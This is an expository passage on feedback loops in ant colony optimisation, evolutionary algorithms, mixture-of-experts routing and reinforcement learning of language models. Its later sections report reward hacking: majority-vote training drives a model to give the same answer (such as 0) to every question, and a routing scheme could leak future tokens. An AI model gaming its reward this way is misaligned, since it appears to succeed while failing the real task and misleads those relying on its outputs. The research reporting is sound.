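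Evaporation has two opposite effects. Bonabeau and colleagues write that it keeps the search from amplifying mediocre links by accident, and it does erase old luck. But it also halves the trail on B in every round when no ant takes B, so the chances of returning to B have a finite sum. A finite sum also allowed natural policy gradient to repeat one action forever, and here it makes permanent lock-in possible even with $\alpha = 1$, where Pólya's urn never produces it.

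In *MAX–MIN Ant System*, Stützle and Hoos (2000) tested this trade-off in their variant of the algorithm by varying $\rho$ between 0.7 and 0.99. Slow evaporation gave better tours in long runs, but fast evaporation did better in short runs because the search concentrated early on the best tours so far.

The algorithm measures each tour's length exactly, so the errors lie in the pheromone trails, which reflect both a link's quality and how often ants have used it. This starts as a measurement loop and also becomes a sampling loop once the ants stop trying the alternatives. The winner can be worse than the alternatives, as A is, or equally good but favored because of an early lead.

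Reinforcement is nevertheless the reason these algorithms work. Stützle and Hoos compared thousands of good solutions to various problems and found that for the travelling salesman problem, shorter tours usually shared more links with the best one. A link in a good early tour is therefore more likely than most to belong in the best tour. For one class of randomly generated assignment problems, where the task is to place facilities to reduce the traffic between them, the correlation between a solution's quality and its similarity to the best solution was almost zero. Early success on these problems is very little help in finding the best solution, and Stützle and Hoos expected ant algorithms to do poorly on them.

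### Limits on the trails

Stützle and Hoos call it stagnation when all the ants build the same tour over and over. Their MAX–MIN Ant System changes three of the original rules. Only one ant adds to the trails after each round, normally the one with the shortest tour of that round. Every trail stays between a minimum and a maximum. All trails start at the maximum, which slows the growth of early differences.

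The maximum is the level that a link's trail would approach if the link belonged to the best known tour in every round, $1/((1-\rho)L)$ for a tour of length $L$. Stützle and Hoos usually set the minimum so that, after the trails have settled, an ant has a 5% chance of rebuilding the best tour exactly. For 100 cities, this requires the ant to follow the strongest trail 97% of the time, so a typical tour departs from the strongest trails in about three places. With about 50 options at an average step, and ignoring distance, the minimum must then be about 1/1,600 of the maximum.

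The two routes show why the rules work well together. Suppose A's trail is at its maximum of 0.67 and B's is at a minimum one-twentieth as strong, with $\alpha = 1$. In 39% of rounds, at least one of the ten ants tries B. That ant has the shortest route, so it alone adds to the trails. B's trail jumps to 0.52 while A's falls to 0.33, and B leads after a single round. The minimum ensures that ants keep trying B from time to time, which deals with the sampling loop. Because only the best ant adds to the trails, nine ants on A no longer outweigh one on B.

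The experiments compared these rules on standard problems, with 25 runs for each average. The figures give the excess over the shortest possible tour.

| Cities | Best ant of the round adds, no minimum | Same, with minimum | Best tour so far adds, no minimum | Same, with minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 0.43% | 0.43% | 1.89% | 0.75% |
| 100 | 0.43% | 0.26% | 2.50% | 0.64% |
| 198 | 1.70% | 1.09% | 4.40% | 2.26% |
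| 318 | 1.43% | 0.75% | 6.02% | 2.08% |

The minimum helps most where the loop is strongest. If only the best tour so far receives reinforcement, one early success can dominate the rest of the run, and without a minimum the result for 318 cities is 6% too long. The minimum made no difference for 51 cities at Stützle and Hoos's usual setting, and a tighter limit gave a slightly worse average, so their statement that the minimum always improved the average is slightly too strong.

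Starting all trails at the maximum instead of the minimum also reduced the excess, from 1.68% to 0.75% for 318 cities.

In tests where each ant also improved its tour by small rearrangements, Stützle and Hoos found that the algorithm could get stuck near a good solution despite the limits, because escaping meant changing many links at once. On two problems where travel times depended on direction, it found the best tour in every run only when it also reset all the trails after a long period without progress. On one problem with 1,577 cities, however, the version without resets did better.

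The recommended minimum also depends on the exponent. Matthews (2008), in *Improved Lower Limits for Pheromone Trails in Ant Colony Optimization*, reports that stagnation still occurs when $\alpha$ is above 1. This is unsurprising, because with $\alpha = 2$ a trail ratio of 1,600 multiplies the odds by about 2.6 million, and the ants in the 100-city example would repeat the same tour about 998 times in 1,000. Matthews proposes limits that take the exponent into account.

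Ant algorithms can also route messages through communications networks, where the problem partly corrects itself. Simulated ants strengthen the routes on which they travelled quickly. If too many messages follow a favoured route, it becomes congested, so the next ants are slow and strengthen it less. Greater use makes the option worse, as with Arthur's hydroelectric dams. Bonabeau and colleagues show a simulation in which traffic suddenly rose for two minutes. The ant-based method, AntNet, delivered as many messages as the best competing methods, with much shorter delays. They considered the results good but wanted intensive tests on real networks.

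### Takeover in evolutionary algorithms

An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of candidate solutions, copies those that score well, and randomly changes the copies. If one candidate's descendants fill the population too early, the search continues only near that candidate. This is called premature convergence. Researchers gauge its speed by the takeover time, which is the number of generations copying alone would need to fill the population with the best candidate.

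A common way to choose parents is a tournament. The program draws two candidates at random and copies the better one. If the best candidate makes up a share $x$ of the population, its share in the next generation is on average

$$1-(1-x)^2,$$

because it loses its place only when both draws miss it. The share nearly doubles at first. In a population of 1,000, one best candidate takes over in about 13 generations. The size of its advantage makes no difference, since the tournament only asks which score is higher. A candidate that is 0.1% better spreads just as fast as one that is twice as good.

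If the program instead copies candidates in proportion to their scores, the odds of drawing the best one are multiplied each generation by the ratio of its score to the others'. The best candidate then takes over in about 20 generations if it scores twice as high as the rest, 145 if it scores 10% higher and 1,400 if it scores 1% higher.

In a population of 100 candidates with identical scores, chance differences in the number of copies accumulate until all candidates descend from a single lucky ancestor, which takes about 200 generations on average. Chance can also eliminate a better candidate before it spreads. When candidates are copied in proportion to their scores, a single candidate that is 10% better than the rest dies out in more than four runs out of five.

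When scores are noisy, a worse candidate can get a high score by luck. If its copies inherit that score without a new test, it can take over as fast as if the score were accurate. Testing every copy afresh makes this less likely, because a lucky score rarely survives many tests.

Usually, though, the scores are correct and the feedback comes from sampling, because the program searches where it already has many candidates. Suppose one candidate scores 60 near the top of a low hill, and another scores 50 at the foot of a higher hill. Under the tournament rule, the first candidate's descendants can crowd out the second's within about a dozen generations, before the second's have climbed the higher hill. As with Arthur's technologies, the early winner is better when the choice is made but has less potential.

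Fitness sharing, which David Goldberg and Jon Richardson introduced in 1987, counters this by dividing each candidate's score by the number of similar candidates:

$$f_i' = \frac{f_i}{\sum_j s(d_{ij})}, \qquad s(d) = \begin{cases} 1 - d/\sigma & \text{if } d < \sigma,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Here $d_{ij}$ measures how different candidates $i$ and $j$ are. An identical copy counts as one, a partly similar candidate as a fraction, and a candidate beyond the radius $\sigma$ as zero.

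Suppose 99 candidates occupy a hill worth 3 and one occupies a distant hill worth 2. The shared scores are 3/99, or about 0.03, and 2, so the lone candidate scores 66 times as high as each of the others. If the program copies candidates in proportion to their shared scores, the next generation has on average 60 candidates on the first hill and 40 on the second. If either hill later exceeds that share, its excess shrinks again. Each option ends up with a share in proportion to its score, as it does when Sinha and colleagues divide reward by probability.

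The method needs a sensible measure of similarity and a good radius. If the radius is too large, the method merges separate hills, and if it is too small, trivial variants of one solution count as different. The method also cannot repopulate a hill that no candidate occupies.

### Mixture-of-experts networks

Many large language models contain a similar competition. In a mixture-of-experts layer, a router sends each token (a word or part of a word) to a few of many sub-networks, called experts, so the model can have a great many parameters while using only a fraction of them for any token. The layer's output is a weighted sum of the chosen experts' outputs.

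Training adjusts the router and the experts together, but an expert learns only from the tokens the router sends it. In *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017) observed that the router tends to settle on the same few experts. They wrote that the imbalance is "self-reinforcing, as the favored experts are trained more rapidly" and the router therefore selects them even more. Later papers call the result routing collapse.

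This loop improves the favoured expert, so later choices to use it are sensible, as in Arthur's model. The early winner need not have been worse than its rivals. All the experts in these experiments had the same architecture and could differ only in their random starting values and the order of the data, so the winner was mostly the one that got ahead first. The loss is what the neglected experts could have learned.

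#### What balance is worth

Shazeer and colleagues added two penalties to the quantity that training minimises. The first measures how unevenly the router distributes its weights in a batch of inputs. It adds up the weights for each expert, divides the standard deviation of these sums by their mean, and squares the result. If four experts have sums of 70, 10, 10 and 10, the result is 1.08, and if all have 25 it is zero. An expert can still receive many tokens with small weights, so the second penalty applies the same formula to an estimate of the number of tokens each expert receives. They also started the router with no preferences and some random noise, which gave every expert roughly equal work at first.

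They then trained one network design with 256 experts and 4 active at a time, varying the strength of these penalties. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next word, so lower is better.

| Strength of the two penalties | Load of the busiest expert relative to the average | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.8 | 39.8 |
| 0.01 each | 1.37 | 35.7 |
| 0.1 each | 1.14 | 35.6 |
| 1.0 each | 1.07 | 35.7 |

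Without a penalty, the busiest expert processed about 28% of all inputs, compared with 1.6% under an even split. The loads were about as uneven as if 25 experts had shared all the work equally and the other 231 had done nothing. In a separate comparison, a network with only 32 experts and balancing penalties reached a perplexity of 39.7, about the same as the unpenalized network with 256, so the loop had wasted nearly all the benefit of the extra experts.

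Nearly all the gain in accuracy came from the weakest penalty, and balancing the load further added none. Balancing is a way to get every expert trained, and some unevenness doesn't reduce accuracy, though it slows computers that host different experts on different chips.

#### Balancing with a bias

Many later models use a single penalty of the form

$$\alpha\sum_i f_i P_i,$$

where $f_i$ is the share of tokens that expert $i$ receives, up to a constant, and $P_i$ is the average score that the router gives it. Training cannot adjust the count $f_i$ directly, so it lowers the scores $P_i$, most strongly for the busiest experts. The strength $\alpha$ is hard to choose. As *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) notes, a strong penalty can harm the main task when it conflicts with the specialisation of experts.

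*Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2024), from DeepSeek and Peking University, replaced the penalty with a bias for each expert. The bias starts at zero, and the router adds it to the expert's score when selecting experts. After each batch, the bias falls by a fixed step if the expert received more tokens than average and rises by the same step if it received fewer.

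Suppose the router scores expert A at 0.60 and expert B at 0.55 for some kind of token, and A is overloaded while B is underused. After each batch, A's bias falls by 0.001 and B's rises by 0.001, so the gap shrinks by 0.002. After 26 batches, B receives those tokens and begins to learn from them. The bias affects only which expert is selected, and the router still weights B's output by its original score.

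Wang and colleagues compared this method with the penalty in models of two sizes. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the busiest expert's excess load fell from 72% above the average to 4%, and perplexity fell from 9.56 to 9.50. In the 3-billion-parameter model, the excess fell from 52% to 4%, and perplexity from 7.97 to 7.92. Balance improved greatly in both models, but perplexity improved by less than 1%, and with one reported figure per model it is hard to know how much of that gain would appear again if the experiment were repeated. A variant of the rule that took larger steps for larger imbalances cut the excess load to 3% but gave a perplexity of 9.53, so here too extra balance did not make the model more accurate.

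Wang and colleagues reject another remedy, in which each expert picks a fixed number of tokens. This guarantees an even load, but whether an expert picks a token depends on the other tokens in the text, including later ones. For a model with 9 such layers, 16 experts and an average of 2 experts per token, they calculate that this could leak about 50 bits per token, enough to identify the next word. A model could then score well in training by using the leaked information instead of predicting the next word, so the remedy for the loop would have made reward hacking possible.

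#### Recent large models

DeepSeek adopted the bias method in a much larger model. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the load stayed balanced throughout training, and the system never dropped tokens because an expert was full. The company also kept a very weak penalty to prevent extreme imbalance within a single text.

Penalties remain a usual component of leading mixture-of-experts models, according to *Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning* (2026). The designs differ in how many tokens they balance over. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (Li, 2026), a survey written with the help of an AI system, reports that Alibaba's 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model balances over a whole global batch. This should leave more room for specialisation, because a text about chemistry can use mainly a few experts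 as long as other texts in the batch use the rest.

The problem has become more important as models have grown sparser. Li reports that Qwen3 activates 8 of its 128 experts, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B 4 of 128, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 8 of 384. In Kimi K2, even a perfectly balanced router sends each expert only about 2% of the tokens, so an expert that gets far less than its share has very little data from which to recover.

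## Training experiments on language models

A language model trained with reinforcement learning produces its own training data by answering questions, and training makes the rewarded answers more likely. In some experiments the model also supplies the reward, through a majority vote over its answers, its confidence in them or its own grading of them. This creates a measurement loop, because an answer scores well when the model already favours it. In other experiments the reward comes from outside, such as from a program that checks answers against a key. The loop then works through sampling, since only answers that the model happens to produce can earn a reward.

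Either loop can magnify luck, but it can also magnify habits the model learned in its earlier training on text. Comparing repeated runs could help to distinguish luck from habit, as with the CoastRunners boat, but few of these experiments do so.

### Reward by majority vote

Suppose the correct answer to a maths problem is 15, and a model's eight attempts give 12 five times, 15 twice and 9 once. A program treats the most common answer as the correct label, and gives a reward of 1 to each answer that matches it and 0 to the rest. The label is therefore 12, and the average reward is 0.625. GRPO subtracts that average from each answer's reward, so each 12 has an advantage of +0.375 and each of the other answers has −0.625. The update makes 12 more likely and 15 less likely. If the rewards had come from an answer key instead, each 15 would have had an advantage of +0.75 and each of the other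 answers −0.25.

The next vote is then more likely to choose 12 again. Suppose, for simplicity, that the model answers only 12 or 15, and answers 12 with a probability of 62.5%. If ties are settled at random, 12 wins about 76% of votes among eight answers and about 98% of votes among 64. A larger vote makes the label steadier but not more accurate. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) states as a proposition that, for a single question, this reward drives the probability of the model's most likely answer to 1, whether the answer is right or wrong.

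In this example, the model's existing tendency determines the outcome. Luck matters when two answers are almost equally likely. If 15 had a probability of 52% and 12 had 48%, 12 would still win the vote 46% of the time with eight answers and 37% of the time with 64. A few early wins could then put 12 ahead permanently.

This kind of amplification helps when the most common answer is usually right. Suppose a model gives the right answer 60% of the time on 70 out of 100 problems, while on the other 30 it gives the same wrong answer 60% of the time and the right one 20% of the time. Its overall accuracy is 48%. If training makes the model always give its most common answer to each problem, accuracy rises to 70%, although the model has learned no mathematics and can no longer solve the other 30 problems.

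### Gains without an answer key

In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models this way on the questions of a test, without its answers. For each question, they sampled 64 answers, took the most common one as the label, and used 32 of the 64 for training. The table shows the percentage of single answers that were correct before and after training. AIME and AMC are American mathematics competitions, MATH-500 is a set of 500 competition problems, and GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions.

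| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |

Some of the gain probably came from better answering habits. Before training, a smaller model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, solved 26% of the easiest MATH-500 problems and 22% of the hardest, so difficulty made surprisingly little difference. Its responses averaged roughly 2,000 tokens, with a limit of 3,072. After training on each level separately, it solved 71% of the easiest problems and 39% of the hardest, and its responses to the easiest were 73% shorter. These results suggest that the model had often rambled or failed to finish with a usable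 answer, and that training corrected this.

Zuo and colleagues also explain how training can work when the vote is often wrong. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's first votes chose the right label for only 37% of problems, yet 92% of the rewards were the same as the answer key would have given. They call this a "lucky hit". It happened because the model's wrong answers were scattered, with the most common answer making up only 16.6% of the total. Suppose the correct answer is 15, and the model answers 12 twice, 15 once and gives five other wrong answers, all different. The vote wrongly picks 12 as the label, but those five answers still correctly receive a reward of 0.

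The 92% reward accuracy is less impressive than it sounds, because if a model solves 13% of the problems, a program that always gave a reward of 0 would be about 87% accurate, and the model would learn nothing from it. Whenever the label is wrong, every answer that gets a reward of 1 is also wrong.

### Why wrong labels can cancel out

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) offer a better explanation in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*. Before Zuo and colleagues' training, a vote among 64 of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers was right on 66.4% of MATH-500 problems. If training had only made the model certain of its favourite answers, the accuracy of single answers could not have exceeded 66.4%. It did, and the accuracy of the vote rose to 85.2%, so the model must have learned something on some problems that helped it on others.

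Wilson and colleagues attribute this to all problems sharing the model's parameters. Each training step adds up the updates from a whole batch of problems. In the models they measured, at batch sizes of 64 to 128, a problem's own answers accounted for less than 1% of the change in how the model answered that problem. They also examined 76 problems on which the vote had picked a wrong answer. By a linear estimate, the combined update still raised the expected score on 82% of them, because the rest of the batch outweighed the wrong label.

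They also compared the direction of updates based on votes with that of updates based on an answer key. In Qwen3-4B-Base, two key-based updates from separate halves of a batch had a cosine similarity of 0.606, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. A vote-based update from one half and a key-based update from the other had a similarity of 0.600. After a correction for sampling noise, the two kinds of update pointed in the same direction, within the margin of error, in all five models they tested.

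What matters is whether the errors have a common direction. Let $R$ be the length of the misdirected part of the update, relative to the key-based update. Then

$$R^2 = \varepsilon\,\frac{s_e^2}{s_g^2}\cdot\frac{1+(\varepsilon B-1)\,\rho_e}{1+(B-1)\,\rho_g},$$

where $B$ is the number of problems in the batch and $\varepsilon$ the share with a wrong label. The typical sizes of the errors and of the key-based updates are $s_e$ and $s_g$, and $\rho_e$ and $\rho_g$ measure how far each group points in a common direction. Suppose half the labels are wrong, the two sizes are equal and $\rho_g$ is 0.02, close to the value that Wilson and colleagues measured. If the errors have nothing in common, $R$ is 0.62 with 16 problems and 0.29 with 256, and it keeps falling towards zero as the batch grows. If the errors are as closely aligned as the correct updates, $R$ never falls below 0.5.

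In an experiment on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, randomly flipping up to 30% of the correct rewards left the direction of the update intact. Flipping the same share by a rule that selected the longest correct answers and the shortest incorrect ones destroyed it. Rewarding confident answers also worked measurably less well than rewarding answers that matched the answer key, because confidence rewards favour the same kind of answer on every problem.

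The comparison leaves out problems whose answers are all wrong. On these, an answer key gives every answer the same reward, so there is no update, while a majority vote may still reinforce one of the wrong answers. Wilson and colleagues could only use problems with a mixture of right and wrong answers, 164 of the 256 in the Qwen3-4B-Base batch. Their result also describes single training steps, and over a full run, training with the key still ended ahead on new problems.

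### Collapse to a single answer

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for longer and on larger sets of problems. Each training step normally used 16 problems, with 32 answers per problem. They tested the model on three sets of competition problems outside the training data and compared the results with those from training on an answer key. At its best, majority-vote training roughly doubled the model's starting accuracy. On two of the training sets, it matched the best results from training on the answer key.

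The third and hardest training set, DAPO, has 17,398 problems. Accuracy on it peaked after about 400 to 600 steps, at roughly three-quarters of the level that training with the answer key eventually reached, and then fell sharply. As it fell, the reward suddenly rose, and so did the KL divergence, which measures how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from the original's. In samples from after the collapse, the model writes nearly random text followed by the same final answer, whatever the question.

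As Shafayat and colleagues point out, nothing in the reward counteracts this. A model that always gives the same answer earns the maximum reward because its answers always agree. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an example from Qwen2.5-3B, trained by majority vote on science questions. At step 846, the model correctly calculated that a sucrose solution needed 68.4 grams of sugar, but then gave 0 as its final answer. It did the same with a question about a turning wheel. All its answers agreed, so all received the full reward.

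This is reward hacking through a measurement loop, and the model still had the ability it was failing to use. Wilson and colleagues' analysis suggests why the collapse spreads to every question. Wrong labels that differ from problem to problem push the model in different directions and largely cancel. But once 0 is common enough to win the vote on several problems, those labels all push the model towards 0, and because the parameters are shared, 0 becomes more likely on other problems too. Linking the two sets of results in this way is an inference, but it fits the fact that the model collapsed soonest on the hardest training set, where it had fewer right answers to keep 0 from winning the vote.

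Repeated training problems cannot fully explain the decline. At 16 problems per step, one pass through DAPO takes about 1,090 steps, so the decline began before the model had seen much more than half of the problems. On an easier training set, the collapse came only when training went beyond two passes.

The objective partly explains the end state, and luck may too. Any fixed answer would earn the full reward, so an early accident might decide which one the model settles on. Or the model may already have tended to answer 0. Here too, runs with different random seeds could distinguish these explanations.

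### Ways to delay the collapse

The simplest remedy is to stop training early. Shafayat and colleagues held back 1% of the DAPO dataset, with answers, and stopped when accuracy on that sample peaked, which was also close to the best stopping point for the other tests. This requires known answers, but only for a small sample.

They also took the labels from votes by the original model and never updated them. Training became much steadier and reached about the same accuracy. This method keeps its initial errors, like an ad system that measures its ads only once. A third approach was to train only on the easiest third of the problems. The frequency of the most common answer was a good enough guide for choosing these problems without an answer key, and the model kept improving over three passes. The most common answer was usually right on these problems, so the loop mostly amplified correct answers.

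Very small training sets also protected the model from learning to give every problem the same answer. When it trained on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, its answers to each problem soon became nearly unanimous, which left almost nothing to update. This locked in its answers, right and wrong, before it could find the shortcut. Fresh problems keep the updates going because there is always some disagreement left to remove.

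*Co-rewarding* (2025) changes how the label is chosen, rewarding answers that agree across the original and rephrased versions of a question. On three Qwen models, accuracy fell sharply during training with majority voting but stayed stable with this method. A fixed answer of 0 would presumably still agree across every rephrasing, so the method makes the shortcut harder to reach but doesn't remove it. The paper also reports results for self-certainty, which rewards the model's own confidence. In several sets of results, its scores were within five points of those for majority voting.

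*Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a majority vote discards information. Splits of 5 to 3 and 8 to 0 produce the same label, although the first is much less certain. Using the whole distribution of answers could reduce the role of chance in close votes, but correcting a mistake that most of the answers share requires outside evidence. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a popular wrong answer gains votes from round to round, and uses checks by external tools to overturn it.

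A warning signal may also help. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning with Majority Voting* (2026) is about the period in which the correct answer loses its majority and the reward stops being reliable. For each problem, its method tracks the share of answers that match the label and how often the label has changed in recent steps. Both can be measured without knowing the right answer. For example, a label that changed in three of the last ten steps indicates a close contest, when luck has the most influence and an intervention could still matter. But these measures can't distinguish a model that has settled on a wrong answer from one that has settled on the right answer, because both show a high match and no label changes.

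### Random rewards

A model's score can rise even when the reward carries no information. Shao and colleagues (2025) reported in *Spurious Rewards* that random rewards improved the maths scores of some Qwen models, but found no such effect in other model families. Zuo and colleagues cite this work as a reason to test their own method on more kinds of model.

The result is puzzling because a random reward has no effect on average. Wilson and colleagues prove that flipping each correct reward with probability $\varepsilon$ multiplies the expected update by $1-2\varepsilon$. Flipping 30% of the rewards leaves 40% of the expected update, while flipping 50% makes the reward random and leaves none. Any systematic gain must therefore come from another part of the training procedure.

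The proposed explanation is clipping, a common safeguard against large updates. When a model makes several updates from the same batch of answers, clipping stops a good score from raising a token's probability once it exceeds, say, 1.2 times its starting value, and stops a bad score from lowering it below 0.8 times that value. For a token that starts at 5%, these limits are 6% and 4%. For one that starts at 90%, they are 108%, which no probability can reach, and 72%. Clipping therefore limits both increases and decreases for the rare token but only decreases for the common one, so random rewards on balance favour what the model already does. Clipping has no effect on the first update from a batch, because the probabilities haven't changed yet. If this explanation is right, the gain should disappear when each batch is used for only one update.

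This would also explain the difference between model families. If a model's most common approach is good but used only part of the time, making it more common raises the score, but if the approach is useless, the score stays the same or falls.

Later critics suggested that the test problems might have been in the model's original training data, a problem called contamination. Noise might then strengthen the recall of memorised solutions, which would look like better reasoning. The two explanations are compatible, because recall is also a habit. Zuo and colleagues found gains from majority voting in models other than Qwen, with Llama-3.1-8B gaining 15 points on MATH-500 and Mistral-Nemo gaining 10. These results are weaker evidence against contamination, because MATH-500 had been public for years and any of these models might have seen it.

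If the improvement recurs with fresh random rewards, it cannot depend on which answers happened to score well. Training has then amplified an existing tendency of the model, even though each reward was random.

### Falling entropy

Entropy measures how varied a model's outputs are. With two possible answers, it is 1 bit at an even split, 0.47 bits at 90% to 10%, and 0.08 bits at 99% to 1%. *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (Cui et al., 2025) examines entropy's tendency to fall during reinforcement learning.

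For a softmax policy, the change in entropy $H$ has a simple form. If $z_i$ is the number from which the policy computes the probability $p_i$ of answer $i$, then

$$\frac{dH}{dt} = -\operatorname{Cov}_p\!\left(\log p_i,\ \frac{dz_i}{dt}\right).$$

When the more likely answers also receive the larger updates, the covariance is positive and entropy falls. Suppose one of two answers is right and training raises its probability. If it starts at 80%, entropy falls from 0.72 bits towards zero. If it starts at 20%, entropy first rises to 1 bit, when the two answers are equally likely, and then falls.

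In both cases the model ends with the right answer and zero entropy, so falling entropy does not indicate an error when only one answer is right. It is harmful when several answers are good or when the model still needs to explore. Entropy that falls from the very start suggests that training is strengthening answers the model already favoured.

High entropy can also be misleading. After the collapse that Shafayat and colleagues describe, the model's text had very high entropy because most of it was nearly random, but its final answers had almost none. Average entropy over all tokens could therefore have looked like healthy variety. In two of Zuo and colleagues' failed runs on AIME 2024, entropy stayed high throughout because the model never settled on anything.

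### Paying more for rare answers

Sinha and colleagues tested inverse probability scaling on HypoSpace, a benchmark where each question has many valid answers. The method divides each answer's reward by the answer's frequency in its group. The benchmark's tasks include naming causal graphs that fit some observations, three-dimensional structures that match a view from above, and logical expressions that fit partial data. They trained Gemma-3 4B, a small Google model, and gave a reward of 1 for any valid answer. The table shows the average share of valid answers that each trained model recovered over many samples, across five runs. FlowRL is a rival method designed to preserve variety.

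| Task | GRPO | FlowRL | GRPO with inverse probability scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs | 16.0% | 12.8% | 43.9% |
| 3D structures | 31.6% | 26.9% | 90.0% |
| Logical expressions | 9.5% | 10.7% | 60.7% |

The gains are large, but the method is sensitive to its settings. For stability, it treats any frequency below a chosen minimum as equal to that minimum. On causal graphs, Sinha and colleagues tried five group sizes and three minimums. Recovery was lowest, at 17.6%, with groups of 4, and highest, at 43.9% (the figure in the table), with groups of 16 and a minimum of 0.2. Keeping that minimum but using groups of 32 lowered recovery to 25.6%, while groups of 64 gave 42.2%. Every setting beat ordinary GRPO, though the weakest did so only narrowly.

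These results provide little evidence about the role of luck. The five GRPO runs recovered nearly the same share of answers, and the reported spread for logical expressions was zero. This suggests that every run preserved a tendency of the original model, although the runs could have recovered different answers and still had equal shares.

In another of their experiments, an agent moves through a grid towards two end points with the same reward, but 35 paths lead to one and only 7 to the other. GRPO found both early in training and then went to the one with 35 paths almost every time, while the scaled version kept using both. The favoured end point's head start came from the layout of the grid, which gave it more paths, so the same head start would recur in most runs.

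#### Molecules

The method also did well at proposing drug molecules. The reward depended on how strongly a molecule was predicted to bind to a protein of the virus that causes Covid-19, how drug-like it was, and whether software could find a way to synthesise it. A harder version of the task allowed only certain kinds of reaction. The table shows the number of different molecules that scored above a threshold, averaged over three runs. REINVENT is an established method for this kind of search.

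| Task and threshold | REINVENT | With inverse probability scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Any synthesis route, 0.80 | 5,695 | 7,371 |
| Any synthesis route, 0.85 | 418 | 1,580 |
| Restricted reactions, 0.80 | 1 | 1,478 |
| Restricted reactions, 0.85 | 0 | 20 |

The comparison replaces REINVENT's learning method with GRPO and also adds the scaling, but it has no row for GRPO alone, so it can't separate their effects. The scaling may not have caused most of the difference, because it can only matter when molecules repeat within a batch. If all 64 molecules in a batch are different, each has a frequency of 1/64 and the scaling multiplies every reward by the same number, which GRPO removes when it standardises the rewards. A run with ordinary GRPO would show how much the scaling contributes.

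Sinha and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that frequency estimates become noisy when the range of possible answers is large or continuous. Most ordinary writing has such a range, and two answers may say the same thing in different words, so the program must first decide whether to count them as one.

### One lucky success

*When Denser Credit Is Not Enough* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studies a case in which luck clearly does enter the training signal. Its language-model agents performed tasks with many steps, such as household chores in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation, and purchases in WebShop, a simulated shop. GiGPO, an extension of GRPO, finds states that several attempts reached and compares what happened after each action taken there.

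In one example, eight attempts reach the same state. Seven take action A, and six of those succeed. One takes action B and also succeeds. If a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0, GiGPO's formula gives each successful attempt an advantage of about +0.38 and the failed one −2.65. The average advantage is then +0.38 for B and −0.05 for A. The update therefore discourages A in favour of B, even though a single trial can't show whether B is any good.

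Such imbalances grow as the agent improves, because it chooses its favourite action more often and rarely tries the others. The share of repeated states where these imbalances could occur rose from 9% to 28% during training. These figures are an upper limit on the problem, because many of the rarely tried actions fail, or succeed on merit rather than by luck.

A mistake of this kind should not last long, because an overestimate leads to the trials that correct it, as in the hot stove model. It is more likely to cause instability than lock-in, and Li and colleagues do report that rewards oscillated late in training. Their correction reduced the standard deviation of the final reward from 0.746 to 0.555.

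The correction pulls the estimate for a rarely tried action towards the average for that state, and it reduces the weight of states where the choice of action explains little of the difference in results. In the example, the reduced weight accounts for nearly all of the correction. Shrinkage moves B's estimated success from 100% to 92% and A's to 86%, and after the method rescales the gap, B still has an advantage of +1.34. The weighting then multiplies this advantage by about 0.02, because success varied almost as much among the attempts that took A as it did overall.

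With a model of 1.5 billion parameters, success rose from 87.5% to 92.7% on ALFWorld and from 64.6% to 71.9% on WebShop. With 7 billion parameters, the gains were only 1.1 points on ALFWorld and 2.3 points on WebShop, the latter smaller than the variation between runs. The smaller model's success on one kind of chore fell from 91.7% to 81.7%. With GiGPO alone, success on ALFWorld rose from 71.9% with 4 attempts per task to 90.6% with 10, as expected if small samples are the problem.

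### Hints that change what the model learns

When a model almost never succeeds, it has little to learn from except its first few successes. In *Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Barke (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B on 500 maths problems, of which it initially solved about 2% per attempt. With groups of 16 answers, ordinary GRPO at first improved faster than versions that gave the model partial solutions as hints, but it fell behind after about 250 of the 500 steps. By the end, the model trained with ordinary GRPO was less likely than the untrained model to solve a problem at least once in many attempts, while both models trained with hints were more likely to.

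Kim and Barke explain that the early successes came from a few problems, and that training reinforced the same narrow behaviour until it displaced other behaviours. Luck may have partly determined which problems these were, since at a success rate of 2%, 72% of groups contain no correct answer. But some problems were also easier for this model from the start. The published averages over three seeds do not separate the effect of luck from that of initial difficulty.

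Hints can introduce a bias of their own. If a model normally produces an answer $x$ with probability $\pi(x)$ and produces it with probability $q(x)$ when guided, training on the guided answers acts as if the reward $R(x)$ were

$$R'(x) = \frac{q(x)}{\pi(x)}\,R(x).$$

Suppose two correct answers each earn a reward of 1. Guidance raises the probability of the first from 1% to 10% and lowers that of the second from 4% to 2%. Their effective rewards are then 10 and 0.5, so training strongly favours the first even though both are correct.

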